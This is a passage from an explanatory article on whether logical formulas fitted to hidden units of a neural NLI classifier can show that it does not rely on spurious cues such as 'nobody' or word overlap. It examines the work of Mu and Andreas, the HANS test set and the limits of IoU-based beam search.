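# Can logical rules over word features show that a neural text classifier does not use a spurious shortcut?

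## Shortcuts in text classifiers and what it means to lack one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "toxic" or "harmless" for a reader's comment. A neural text classifier does this with a network of simple arithmetic units, whose connection weights its developers tune on a large number of labelled examples. The tuning rewards only correct labels. So if some surface property of the text, called a cue, tends to occur with a particular label, the network can score well by responding to the cue instead of doing the reasoning that the task calls for. A classifier that does this has taken a shortcut, and it makes mistakes on text where the cue no longer predicts the label.

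Researchers can expose some shortcuts by describing, with a logical formula over words, when a unit inside the network becomes active. But anyone about to deploy a classifier would usually prefer to find that it does not rely on a given cue. Establishing this kind of absence claim is much harder than finding a shortcut, and most of the difficulty exists before any formula is used.

### A task and a classifier

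Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. The classifier picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be true or false. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

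Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a typical small classifier for this task. A recurrent network reads each sentence in both directions and condenses it into 512 numbers. The classifier combines the two lists, their elementwise product and their elementwise difference into one list of 2,048 numbers, which it passes through two layers of 1,024 hidden units each. A hidden unit's value is a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, with negative results set to zero. The unit fires when this value exceeds a threshold, here zero. The final layer turns the last 1,024 values into three scores, and the scores into a probability for each label. One of the units that Mu and Andreas examined fires largely for hypotheses containing words such as "sleeping" or "sitting", and another responds to "nobody".

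### How cues get into the data

Both words reflect how the training data was written. Mu and Andreas trained their classifier on the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises are image captions. Crowd workers saw a caption and wrote three new sentences, one per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed that the workers developed quick recipes. To contradict a caption, they wrote that nobody was doing the activity, or that the person was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For an entailed sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal" and the beach with "outdoors". For a neutral one, they added a purpose or a motive. The dog example above comes from the workers' instructions and already contains "animals" and "outdoors", so the instructions may have caused part of the pattern.

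The resulting regularities are strong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labelled contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words and punctuation marks in total are neutral, while short ones are more likely to be entailment. To measure the combined effect of such cues, they trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. This hypothesis-only baseline should do no better than guessing, since the label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. It classified 67.0% of SNLI correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later corpus that crowd workers wrote in the same way for several genres of text, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test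 sets, against about 35%.

The baseline's accuracy comes from many small cues added together, and even the most telling words are fairly rare. Deleting examples that contain a cue can create a new one. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports high accuracy for hypothesis-only classifiers on NLI pairs that language models wrote.

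Another kind of cue is the relation between the two sentences. In MNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise usually follows from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates, in which every hypothesis reuses the premise's words but the rule fails half the time. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", but a classifier that relies on word overlap will predict that it does. The four classifiers they tested, all trained on MNLI, scored well on ordinary MNLI pairs. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where chance is 50%. BERT, then the strongest of the four, got 0% on swaps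 of subject and object but 39% on sentences with a conjunction ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"), so a pure overlap rule does not describe BERT's behavior exactly.

These studies are old, and classifiers have improved since, though less than one might expect. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT on MNLI again and measured about 52% on all of HANS, where answering "entailment" every time yields 50%. RoBERTa, which has the same design but more extensive pretraining, reached 74.5%. Much larger models can still fail when developers fine-tune them for the task. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on a small part of MNLI. Both scored at least 92% on MNLI's matched validation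 set, but they scored 45.1% and 39.2% on the half of HANS where the overlap rule fails. The small training set may partly explain these low scores. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI from instructions alone. GPT-4o has since had several successors, so current models probably score higher on HANS.

Dataset builders have also started to filter their examples. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule that guesses the label from word overlap alone gets a weighted F1 (a measure that balances missed and false labels) of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hardest filtered portion.

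### Correlation, representation, reliance

It is tempting to read all this as a catalogue of what NLI classifiers do. Strictly, the word statistics and the hypothesis-only baselines describe the data. Three different statements are in play:

- The cue *correlates* with a label: the label is more common among examples that contain the cue.
- The network *represents* the cue: its presence can be read off the hidden units.
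- The classifier *relies* on the cue: the prediction, or its probability, changes when the cue changes and everything relevant to the true label stays fixed.

Neither of the first two implies the third.

A pattern can correlate with a label without a classifier relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in MNLI, the odds of contradiction are ten times as high for pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis as for other pairs. Yet when they edited the pattern out, neither BERT nor RoBERTa met their criterion for reliance. A network that compares the two sentences properly does not need the correlation to classify such pairs correctly.

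The same gap undermines a common inference from hypothesis-only baselines. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their baseline got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three ordinary classifiers scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such classifiers rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The drop is consistent with that conclusion, but the hard pairs may also be hard for other reasons. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues also point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) that the baseline is a separate network that never had a premise to use. Its success shows only that a classifier could label many pairs correctly without the premise.

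Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a classifier that sees both sentences relies on the hypothesis alone. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-counting classifier got right, then rewrote the premise by hand to change the true label while keeping the hypothesis the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A classifier that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times. Their RoBERTa classifier gave the correct new answer in 76% to 90% of the SNLI cases for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, neutral to entailment, it was correct in only 42%, which is hard to reconcile with the title's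 unqualified "they don't".

Other evidence suggests that models do sometimes use such shortcuts. In *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), RoBERTa was 23.3 percentage points more accurate on easy hypotheses than on hard ones when given premises that carried no useful information. That looks like reliance on the hypothesis, but such premises are unlike anything in the training data, and a network may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs than on normal ones. Elazar and colleagues swapped in premises from other examples across ten datasets and found that the degree of reliance depends mainly on the dataset. It seems safest to conclude that a correlation in the data is a reason to suspect that a model relies on it, and that models sometimes do.

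Representation is easier to mistake for reliance, because it concerns the network itself. Researchers often test for it with a probe, a small second classifier that predicts a property of the sentence from the hidden units. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks trained on tasks that required a property, such as the tense of the verb, with networks trained on tasks that did not. The probes did about equally well on both, which suggests that a network can represent information it does not need.

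This can happen even in the last hidden layer. The classifier computes a score s for each label and converts the scores into probabilities by dividing e^s for that label by the sum of e^s over all three labels. Suppose a unit has the value h when "nobody" occurs and zero otherwise, and adds 0.5h to all three scores. Every term in the fraction is then multiplied by e^(0.5h), which cancels, so the probabilities do not change. A formula such as "the hypothesis contains nobody" would describe this unit without error, but it would not show whether the classifier relies on the word.

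### One counterexample against every input

Testing whether a classifier relies on a cue requires changing the cue and observing the output. A counterfactual edit is a small rewrite that removes or adds a cue while keeping the true label. For example, the premise "The hall is empty" entails the hypothesis "Nobody is in the hall", and the label is still entailment if the hypothesis is changed to "The hall is deserted". If the classifier answers "contradiction" to the first version and "entailment" to the second, its prediction depended on the word "nobody" where the word should have made no difference.

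A single pair of sentences is enough to show that the classifier uses the shortcut, provided the edit changed nothing else that matters. Correct predictions on other inputs cannot overturn that result. In this pair, the second hypothesis is also one word shorter, and short hypotheses in SNLI are more likely to be labelled entailment, so a careful tester would also try a rewrite of equal length.

Showing that a classifier lacks a shortcut is harder than showing that it relies on one, because a single example is not enough. Write x for a premise and hypothesis, e(x) for the same pair after the edit, and f for the label that the classifier predicts. Reliance means that f(e(x)) ≠ f(x) for at least one x. Absence means that f(e(x)) = f(x) for every x in some set S or, if probabilities matter, that they never shift by more than a small tolerance. If a thousand edits leave the label unchanged, they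 confirm this only for the thousand pairs tested. Similarly, very low accuracy on HANS is good evidence that a classifier relies on word overlap, but a perfect score would show only that it handles 30 templates.

People who report that a classifier does not use a cue may therefore be claiming very different things. These claims have three levels of strength, but the literature has no settled names for them.

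The weakest claim is that a search found no reliance on a shortcut after someone tried a number of edits or inspected a number of units. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find a shortcut if there was one, and reports often leave that out. Srikanth and Rudinger's finding is a claim of this kind if one reads it as a claim of absence. It is based on 600 edited examples, written by one person and checked by another, for classifiers trained on two datasets.

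A stronger claim is that, on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the edit changes the prediction in at most a fraction r of cases. Random sampling can support this claim. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no change in 299 independent draws would be 0.99^299, just under 5%, so 299 draws without a change show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a change. The bound holds only for the distribution sampled, which matters because datasets differ in how often a shortcut gives the wrong answer. By McCoy and colleagues' count, a classifier that answered "entailment" to every full-overlap pair would be wrong on 11% of such pairs in MNLI's training set. On HANS, it would be wrong on half of them.

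The strongest claim is that the classifier does not rely on the cue for any input in a stated set. Only an argument that establishes this is a certificate. A certificate has no error rate and does not assume which inputs are likely, so it still holds when someone picks inputs from the set to try to break it. The set has to be explicit, and the certificate's value depends on which inputs the set contains. If the set contains only sentences that a few templates can generate, one could run the classifier on every sentence. This is impossible for anything like free text, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different strings of twenty words, so the argument has to come from the network's weights.

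## How a formula is fitted to a hidden unit

Mu and Andreas run the classifier on a fixed set of inputs, record which ones make a given hidden unit fire, and search for a combination of simple properties that holds for the same inputs. The search uses only these records from the network, not its weights, so a formula describes only what the unit did on the inputs in that set.

The idea started with Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It labels each unit of an image classifier with the one visual concept, such as "water" or "bed", that best matches the image regions where the unit is active. A single concept is often too narrow. In the classifier that Mu and Andreas examined, the best single label for one unit was "bullring", but the unit was also active for pitches, volleyball courts and baseball fields. Mu and Andreas therefore allowed combinations of concepts,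 and then applied the same search to text.

### The search

The researcher runs the classifier on every input x in the probing set and records the unit's activation, a(x). M(x) is then set to 1 if a(x) exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. For the text classifier, the threshold is zero. For image classifiers, Mu and Andreas followed Network Dissection and gave each unit its own threshold, chosen so that the unit's activation exceeds it at 0.5% of image positions.

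The researcher also needs a list of word features. Each feature is a function that returns 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it does not. AND, OR and NOT combine features into a formula L, which also returns 1 or 0 for each input. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (number of inputs where M(x) = 1 and L(x) = 1) / (number of inputs where M(x) = 1 or L(x) = 1)

IoU is 1 if the formula is true on exactly the inputs where the unit fires, and 0 if the formula is never true when the unit fires. Inputs where the unit does not fire and the formula is false do not count. If they did, it would be very easy to find a high-scoring formula for a unit that rarely fires. For example, if a unit fires on 5% of inputs, a formula that is never true agrees with it on the other 95%, but has an IoU of 0.

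The search itself has four steps:

1. Score every single feature and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten by every feature in the list, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and go back to step 2, until the formulas reach a preset length, counted in features.
4. Return the formula with the highest IoU.

Computer scientists call this a beam search, and the ten formulas that survive each round are the beam.

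In a toy example with five sentence pairs, the hidden unit fires on the first four. The feature "hyp:sleeping" is true if the hypothesis contains "sleeping", and "pre:sitting" is true if the premise contains "sitting".

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| hyp:sleeping | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| hyp:sleeping OR hyp:sitting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
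| (hyp:sleeping OR hyp:sitting) AND NOT pre:sitting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Adding "hyp:sitting" makes the formula match pair 3, but also pair 5, where the unit does not fire. The premise of pair 5 also contains "sitting", so adding AND NOT "pre:sitting" excludes that pair. On its own, "pre:sitting" has an IoU of 0, because the unit does not fire on pair 5, the only pair with this feature. A researcher who scored only single features would not connect it with the unit.

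The formula still misses pair 4. If pair 4 is the only pair whose hypothesis contains "bed", adding OR "hyp:bed" raises the IoU to 1. But the formula would then need four features to describe five pairs, and the score is the same whether "bed" matters to the unit or just happened to occur in the right pair.

### The sentences and the features

For text, Mu and Andreas examined the 1,024 units in the second and final hidden layer of the small recurrent classifier described above. Earlier studies of text networks had mostly followed recurrent units as the network read a sentence word by word. In most NLI classifiers, those units are far from the prediction. A unit in the final hidden layer has one activation for each sentence pair, so its formula can refer to both the premise and the hypothesis.

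The probing set is the SNLI validation set, about 10,000 pairs that are separate from the training data. Many units never fire or fire only rarely, so the study excludes every unit that fires on fewer than 500 pairs.

Each of the 2,000 most common words in the dataset has two features, one for the premise and one for the hypothesis. So does each part-of-speech tag, such as NN for a singular noun or JJ for an adjective. Four more features are true if the overlap between the two sentences exceeds 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, where overlap is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. That makes a little over 4,000 features.

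The text version also has an extra operator, NEIGHBORS, for units that respond to a group of related words. It replaces a word by the five words closest to it in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words from similar contexts lie close together, and joins the five with OR:

NEIGHBORS(C)(x) = C₁(x) OR C₂(x) OR C₃(x) OR C₄(x) OR C₅(x)

In slides on the method, Mu and Andreas list the neighbors of "bike" as "bike", "bicycle", "biking", "car" and "bus". The last two are not synonyms of "bike", and the slides also use "riding a bus" as a hypothesis that contradicts a premise about riding a bike. The operator can therefore group words that the classifier has to distinguish.

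The feature list is too long to try every formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, count the formulas that can be built by adding one new feature at a time. With m features and three ways to attach each new one, there are 3^(k−1) × m × (m−1) × … × (m−k+1) formulas of length k. For 4,000 features and a length of five, that is more than 8 × 10^19. A beam search of width ten checks roughly half a million of them for each unit, so it can miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin's search always finds the best formula of this kind, but so far only for image classifiers.

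Growing a formula one feature at a time also excludes some rules. Suppose a unit fires when the premise contains "outdoors" and the hypothesis "indoors", or when the premise contains "standing" and the hypothesis "sitting". Mu and Andreas's definition of a formula allows this rule, but their search cannot build it, whatever the length limit. The last feature the search adds can always settle the result alone, but no single word can do that in this rule. If the feature is added with AND, the formula is false whenever the feature is false, and if it is added with OR, the formula is true whenever the feature is true. This limits the method for NLI, because comparing particular words in the premise with words in the hypothesis is a large part of the task. A unit that made several such comparisons would get a formula that covers only part of what it does.

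### Five units

Mu and Andreas illustrate their results with formulas of at most five features. Five of their units show how varied the results are:

| Unit | Formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | (hyp:eating OR hyp:sitting OR hyp:sleeping OR hyp:sits) AND NOT pre:sits | 0.239 |
| 870 | hyp:dancing OR (NOT pre:woman AND (hyp:eating OR (pre:man AND NOT hyp:man))) | 0.123 |
| 99 | pre:tv OR pre:basket OR (overlap-75% AND NOT pre:people AND NOT hyp:JJ) | 0.118 |
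| 39 | hyp:nobody AND NOT pre:hair AND NOT pre:RB AND NOT pre:'s | 0.465 |
| 473 | (pre:NN OR pre:NNS) AND NOT (hyp:sleeping OR hyp:alone OR hyp:nobody) | 0.586 |

NNS is the tag for plural nouns and RB the tag for adverbs. The formulas for units 870, 99 and 473 list their conditions in a different order from the paper's but are equivalent. The paper prints the formula for unit 15 without the outer brackets. Since the search adds one feature at a time, the last condition should apply to everything before it.

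Unit 15 is the clearest case. Crowd workers used its words to contradict a caption without much thought, and both example pairs for this unit fit the formula. In one, the premise describes a person walking through an airport and the hypothesis describes a woman who "sits in the lobby". But the IoU is only 0.239, so the unit and the formula are both active on fewer than a quarter of the pairs where at least one of them is active.

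Mu and Andreas call unit 870 gender-sensitive because the core of its formula requires "man" in the premise and not in the hypothesis. In one of their two examples for the unit, the premise is "A guy pointing at a giant blackberry" and the hypothesis is "A woman tearing down a giant display". The formula is false for this pair because the premise contains "guy" instead of "man", yet the unit's activation is 29.3, higher than on the example that fits the formula. The unit may well be gender-sensitive, but the formula captures that pattern only when the premise contains "man".

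Unit 99 is meant to show that the classifier has a unit for word overlap. The features "pre:basket" and "pre:tv" have no obvious connection with overlap and may be there only because a few pairs with these words happened to activate the unit. It is also unclear what the overlap feature measures. One of the example pairs is "A woman in a light blue jacket is riding a bike" with "A women in a jacket riding a bike" (the misspelling is in SNLI). By the paper's definition, the two sentences overlap by about half, so "overlap-75%" should be false. In their slides, Mu and Andreas give a pair with the correct spelling and list "overlap-75%" among its features, although the definition yields 67%. The code may instead measure the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, since both pairs would then exceed 75%.

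The difference matters for detecting the overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues studied. A four-word hypothesis taken entirely from a twelve-word premise fully meets their rule, but its overlap is only 33% by the definition above.

Unit 39, the "nobody" unit, has the most striking formula, but its IoU of 0.465 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the setup. The selection rule requires a unit to fire on at least 500 pairs, so the formula would have to be true on at least 233 of them. More than 2% of all hypotheses would then have to contain "nobody", which looks like far too many for such a rare word. Unit 39 most likely fires on fewer than 500 pairs and was included despite the rule. The odd exclusions for "hair" and "'s" also suggest this, since removing the few pairs with those words can raise the score noticeably only if the formula covers few pairs. The unit may still detect "nobody",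 but the evidence for its formula is probably a small number of sentences.

Unit 473 has the highest IoU of the five, yet Mu and Andreas label it "unclear" and say that their features do not explain it well. Almost every caption contains a noun, so this formula is true for nearly every pair unless the hypothesis contains "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". A formula that is true for every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the unit fires, so a unit that fires on 58% of pairs scores 0.58 with a formula that explains nothing. Comparing the IoU of two units is therefore misleading unless they fire about equally often. Unit 15's IoU of 0.239 may well reflect a better explanation than unit 473's 0.586.

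These units were chosen as illustrations, but the appendix also lists the first 25 units that pass the selection rule and do not appear in the main text. Most of their formulas have an IoU between 0.12 and 0.43. Several match the patterns that Gururangan and colleagues found in the crowd workers' writing. The formula for unit 302 is true if the hypothesis contains "for", "to", "home", "after" or "their" (IoU 0.226), and the unit fires strongly when a hypothesis adds a destination, as in "toddler is walking to his mom". Workers often added such details to write a neutral sentence. The formula for unit 362 uses "outdoors", "outside", "near", "there" and "not" (IoU 0.188), and the first two words are typical of entailed sentences. The list is decent evidence that the classifier's hidden units respond to the cues in its training data. However, most of the formulas describe their units only loosely,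 and many consist mainly of general conditions such as "the premise contains a noun".

### The length limit

Raising the length limit cannot make the best formula worse, since all the shorter ones remain candidates. For the image classifier, the mean IoU rises from 0.059 with one feature to 0.099 with ten, and further features add little. For the NLI classifier, the scores are still rising past a length of thirty. Mu and Andreas take this to mean that longer formulas explain more of what the units do. That is probably true in part, because a unit near the output may respond to dozens of words. But the search scores each formula on the same 10,000 pairs it uses to pick the features, so some of the increase may come from chance, as with the word "bed" in the toy case. Testing the finished formulas on new pairs would show how much of the increase is due to chance.

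The paper also reports that formulas become more distinctive with length. With one feature, only 39% of the formulas belong to a single unit, and the most common one, "pre:NN", is the best description of 17 units. With three features, 86% are unique, with five 96%, and with ten 100%. The paper interprets this as a sign that units specialize. But the number of possible formulas grows so fast with length that two units would rarely get exactly the same long formula even if they did almost the same thing. For example, the formulas for units 0 and 270 both require an overlap of at most 50% and a hypothesis without "outside" or "near", but both count as unique because their other two conditions differ.

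For absence claims, the more important effect of the limit is that formulas leave out words the unit responds to, because a formula of length five can mention at most five of some 4,000 features. Unit 70 seems to be an example. Its formula is true if the hypothesis contains "in", "nobody" or "sitting" and the overlap is at most 75%, or if the hypothesis contains "cat". The formula does not include "swimming", but the three pairs that Mu and Andreas show for this unit, with activations of about 38 to 40, all have hypotheses about people swimming, one in the ocean, one in a pool and one in a lake.

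Adding "swimming" to the formula would not improve its fit on these three examples, because their hypotheses also contain "in", which already makes the formula true. The word could raise the IoU only through pairs that the other features do not cover. The threshold also hides the pattern, because an activation of 40 counts the same as one of 0.1. This case shows how a formula can omit a word that occurs in all of a unit's strongest examples, though three examples are too few to prove that unit 70 responds to "swimming" in particular.

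### Other networks

Most later work on the method has been on images. La Rosa and Gilpin describe extensions that add relations between concepts, such as relative position and hierarchy. They also describe a version that groups a unit's activations into ranges and fits a formula to each range. This version would suit text well because it could give unit 70 one formula for its weak activations and another for its strong ones.

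Other changes make the search faster or the features easier to obtain. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a more recent beam search that estimates each candidate's IoU from stored statistics, then calculates the exact value only if the estimate beats the lowest score in the beam. The paper also uses image models to mark where each concept appears, which people previously did by hand. For one range of activations, the mean IoU was between 0.107 and 0.165 depending on the image model, compared with 0.152 for human annotations. The score therefore depends on the source of the features as well as on the unit. Text features that only check for a word avoid this problem because a program can detect them without error, but features for meaning would not.

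The text half of the original study has had less influence. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists the method as one of two that summarize an aspect of a text model with general rules. It ranks rules as the most abstract kind of explanation, and warns that abstract explanations are easier to understand but may reflect the model less closely. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates textual explanations of hidden units, leaves the NLI experiment out of its description of the method. It describes the method as needing images with marked regions and as applicable mainly to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers at the time of the original study.

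No published work appears to have repeated the formula search on a transformer text classifier, such as one built on BERT or RoBERTa. In 2026, La Rosa and Gilpin still listed transformers and domains other than images as future work. The closest study, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), computes an input vector that strongly activates a single BERT unit and compares it with the vectors of real words. This may suggest a word for the unit, but it does not produce a formula or an IoU.

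To repeat the search on a transformer, a researcher would have to decide which activations to use or how to combine them, because most units have a separate activation for every word in the input. Zero is also a less natural threshold in BERT, whose hidden layers do not simply set negative values to zero. Neither problem looks insurmountable, but so far the formulas describe a single recurrent classifier from 2020, while most of the tests with edited sentences described above concern BERT and RoBERTa.

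## What the word list and the test sentences leave out

A classifier's hidden units may respond to the word "naked" even if none of the formulas fitted to them contains it. In their paper's statement on broader impact, Mu and Andreas warn that a missing explanation does not prove that the model does not encode the concept, and that a property missing from the annotations cannot appear in any formula. They also point out that explanations of single units cannot detect a concept that the network spreads over several units.

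A cue can be missing from the formulas even when a single unit responds to it. The feature list may not contain the cue, or the cue may be too rare in the probing set. The unit may fire too rarely to have a formula, or a more common word that occurs in the same sentences may take the cue's place.

### Properties that are not on the list

Mu and Andreas added the four overlap features to their list of words and tags because McCoy and colleagues had already described the overlap shortcut. Without those features, unit 99 would have received a formula of only words and tags, and nobody would have labelled it an overlap unit.

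No feature represents sentence length, although Gururangan and colleagues had already shown that length is also a cue. If a unit fired for long hypotheses, the search would have to describe it with words and tags that are more common in long sentences. Unit 390 could be such a case. Its formula mainly matches hypotheses that contain a preposition, "to", a possessive pronoun or a proper noun (IoU 0.422), and the unit's strongest example is a hypothesis of 19 words. But the next two are of ordinary length, so it is hard to tell whether the unit responds to length.

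The features also ignore word order. Suppose the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the two hypotheses are an exact copy of it and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The premise entails only the copy, but both hypotheses contain the same words and tags, and both overlap completely with the premise. Any formula over these features is therefore true for both hypotheses or false for both. If a unit fires for only one of them, no such formula can describe it correctly.

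*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer set of rules. The researchers studied GPT-2 small, an early language model that predicts the next word of a text. Each of its attention heads takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the text. For each head, the researchers trained a small auxiliary network that breaks the head's output into up to 2,048 components, which they call attention features. Like a hidden unit, an attention feature is active on some inputs and inactive on others.

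The simplest of their rules is a skip-gram, which requires one word to appear somewhere before another. For example, one attention feature is active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. A formula over word features could require both words but could not require them to be in that order. Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, which depend on how often a word occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times, whereas a word feature has the same value whether the word occurs once or five times.

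Absence rules describe words that suppress a feature. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but not if "twitter" also occurs. An attention head takes a weighted average over words, and the weights add up to one, so adding a word reduces the shares of the others. Suppose "://" has a raw weight of 3 and all other words together have a weight of 1, which gives "://" a share of 3/4. Adding "twitter" with a raw weight of 6 lowers that share to 3/10, and the feature may become inactive even though "twitter" itself contributes almost nothing to it.

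A boolean formula can express this kind of rule with AND NOT, but only if "twitter" is on the list and enough of the test sentences contain it. Between 5% and 25% of the inputs that match a feature's skip-gram also contain a suppressing word. The inputs that activate the feature most strongly tend not to contain the suppressing word, so looking at them would not help find it. To check that the word causes the suppression, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of it to the start of inputs that activate a feature. The average activation fell further with each copy. They give the share of first-layer features with a suppressing word as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another, and report that such words are more common in higher layers.

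Friedman and colleagues also tested how well skip-grams alone predict whether a feature is active, using precision (the share of predicted activations that really occur) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict). Skip-grams described most features well, but it took around 100 per feature, and the fit was worse in higher layers. The test is rather lenient, as they acknowledge, because it compares a feature's strongest examples with random inputs on which the feature is inactive. Random inputs seldom resemble the strong examples closely enough to expose a rule that is too broad.

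GPT-2 is not a text classifier, and the recurrent network Mu and Andreas studied has no attention heads, so these results do not show that the network's units count words or track their order. The results are more relevant to classifiers built on BERT or RoBERTa, which use attention in every layer.

### Rare cues

Even if the list contains a cue, the probing set may contain too few examples of it. If the cue never occurs there, its feature is false for every pair. Adding that feature to a formula with OR or AND NOT then changes nothing, and adding it with AND makes the formula false for every pair, so including it does not help the search.

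Most cues do occur, but not often. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) lists the SNLI words most closely tied to one label. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions. "Because" occurs 23 times and "least", as in "at least two people", only 10 times. No part of SNLI is much smaller than the probing set, so the probing set probably does not contain many more examples of these words.

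To see what happens to such a cue, suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs. So far, the search has found a formula that is true for 240 of those 1,000 pairs and for no others, and the formula has room for one more feature.

| Formula | Firing pairs covered | Other pairs covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current formula | 240 | 0 | 240/1,000 = 0.24 |
| OR the cue | 260 | 0 | 260/1,000 = 0.26 |
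| OR a more common word | 300 | 0 | 300/1,000 = 0.30 |
| OR a common but imprecise word | 340 | 200 | 340/1,200 = 0.28 |

The cue explains 20 pairs that the formula missed, without errors, but the more common word explains 60, so the common word fills the last open place. Even the imprecise word, which is wrong for two thirds of the pairs it adds, scores higher than the cue.

More generally, if a formula covers a of the firing pairs and the union in the IoU contains u pairs, the IoU is a/u. Using OR to add a word that covers k more firing pairs and brings j new false alarms changes the IoU to (a + k)/(u + j), which is higher whenever k/j is greater than a/u. At an IoU of 0.24, a word that adds 25 firing pairs and 100 false alarms still raises the score slightly. The search therefore favors common words over precise ones more strongly when the formula fits poorly.

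A longer formula would eventually include the cue, but only after the words that add more than 20 pairs, and some of those words may fit by chance.

The IoU also does not measure how much a cue affects the prediction. Even if the classifier answered "contradiction" on all 20 of these pairs only because of the cue, including it would add just 0.02 to the IoU. Adding a word that occurs in ten pairs, such as "least", with OR raises the IoU by at most 10 divided by the number of pairs on which the unit fires. This is 0.02 for a unit that fires on 500 pairs and about 0.003 for one that fires on 3,000.

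The beam search can also miss a cue that belongs in the best formula. In slides from 2026, La Rosa and Gilpin report that beam search returned a suboptimal formula in 9% to 39% of cases, depending on which of four image classifiers they examined.

Checking the pairs that contain the cue directly, without the formulas, proves little when there are few of them. If a unit stays inactive on all ten pairs with "least", we can rule out only firing rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, since 0.74^10 is about 5%.

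### Units without a formula

The minimum of 500 firing pairs leaves most units without a formula. Mu and Andreas's statistics on repeated formulas give a rough estimate of how many units pass. With three features, nine formulas describe more than one unit. These make up 14% of the distinct formulas, so there are about 64 in total. Each describes 1.20 units on average, so about 77 units pass, less than 8% of the 1,024 in the layer. The appendix suggests a similar number, since the first 25 passing units, excluding those in the main text, are spread over units 0 to 390.

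An excluded unit that never fires on any input does not matter for a claim that the classifier does not use a shortcut, but a unit that was inactive on 10,000 image captions may still fire on other text. The other excluded units fire occasionally, and a unit that responds only to a rare cue would likely be among them.

Unit 39, the "nobody" unit, seems to belong to this group, although it has a formula. If "nobody" occurs in about 52 pairs, the unit's IoU of 0.465 means it fires on at most about 112 pairs (52/0.465). If Mu and Andreas had applied their rule strictly, their clearest example of a shortcut unit would have had no formula. "Nobody" would still have appeared in the formulas for units 70 and 473, but only as one condition among several.

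A minimum is reasonable because if a unit fires on only 50 pairs, a search over some 4,000 features can easily find a combination that fits them by chance. Lowering the minimum would produce formulas for more units, but they would be less reliable. Ignoring rare units makes sense when looking for examples of shortcuts, but not when claiming that a shortcut is absent, because even a unit that seldom fires can change the prediction when it does.

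### Words that take the place of a cue

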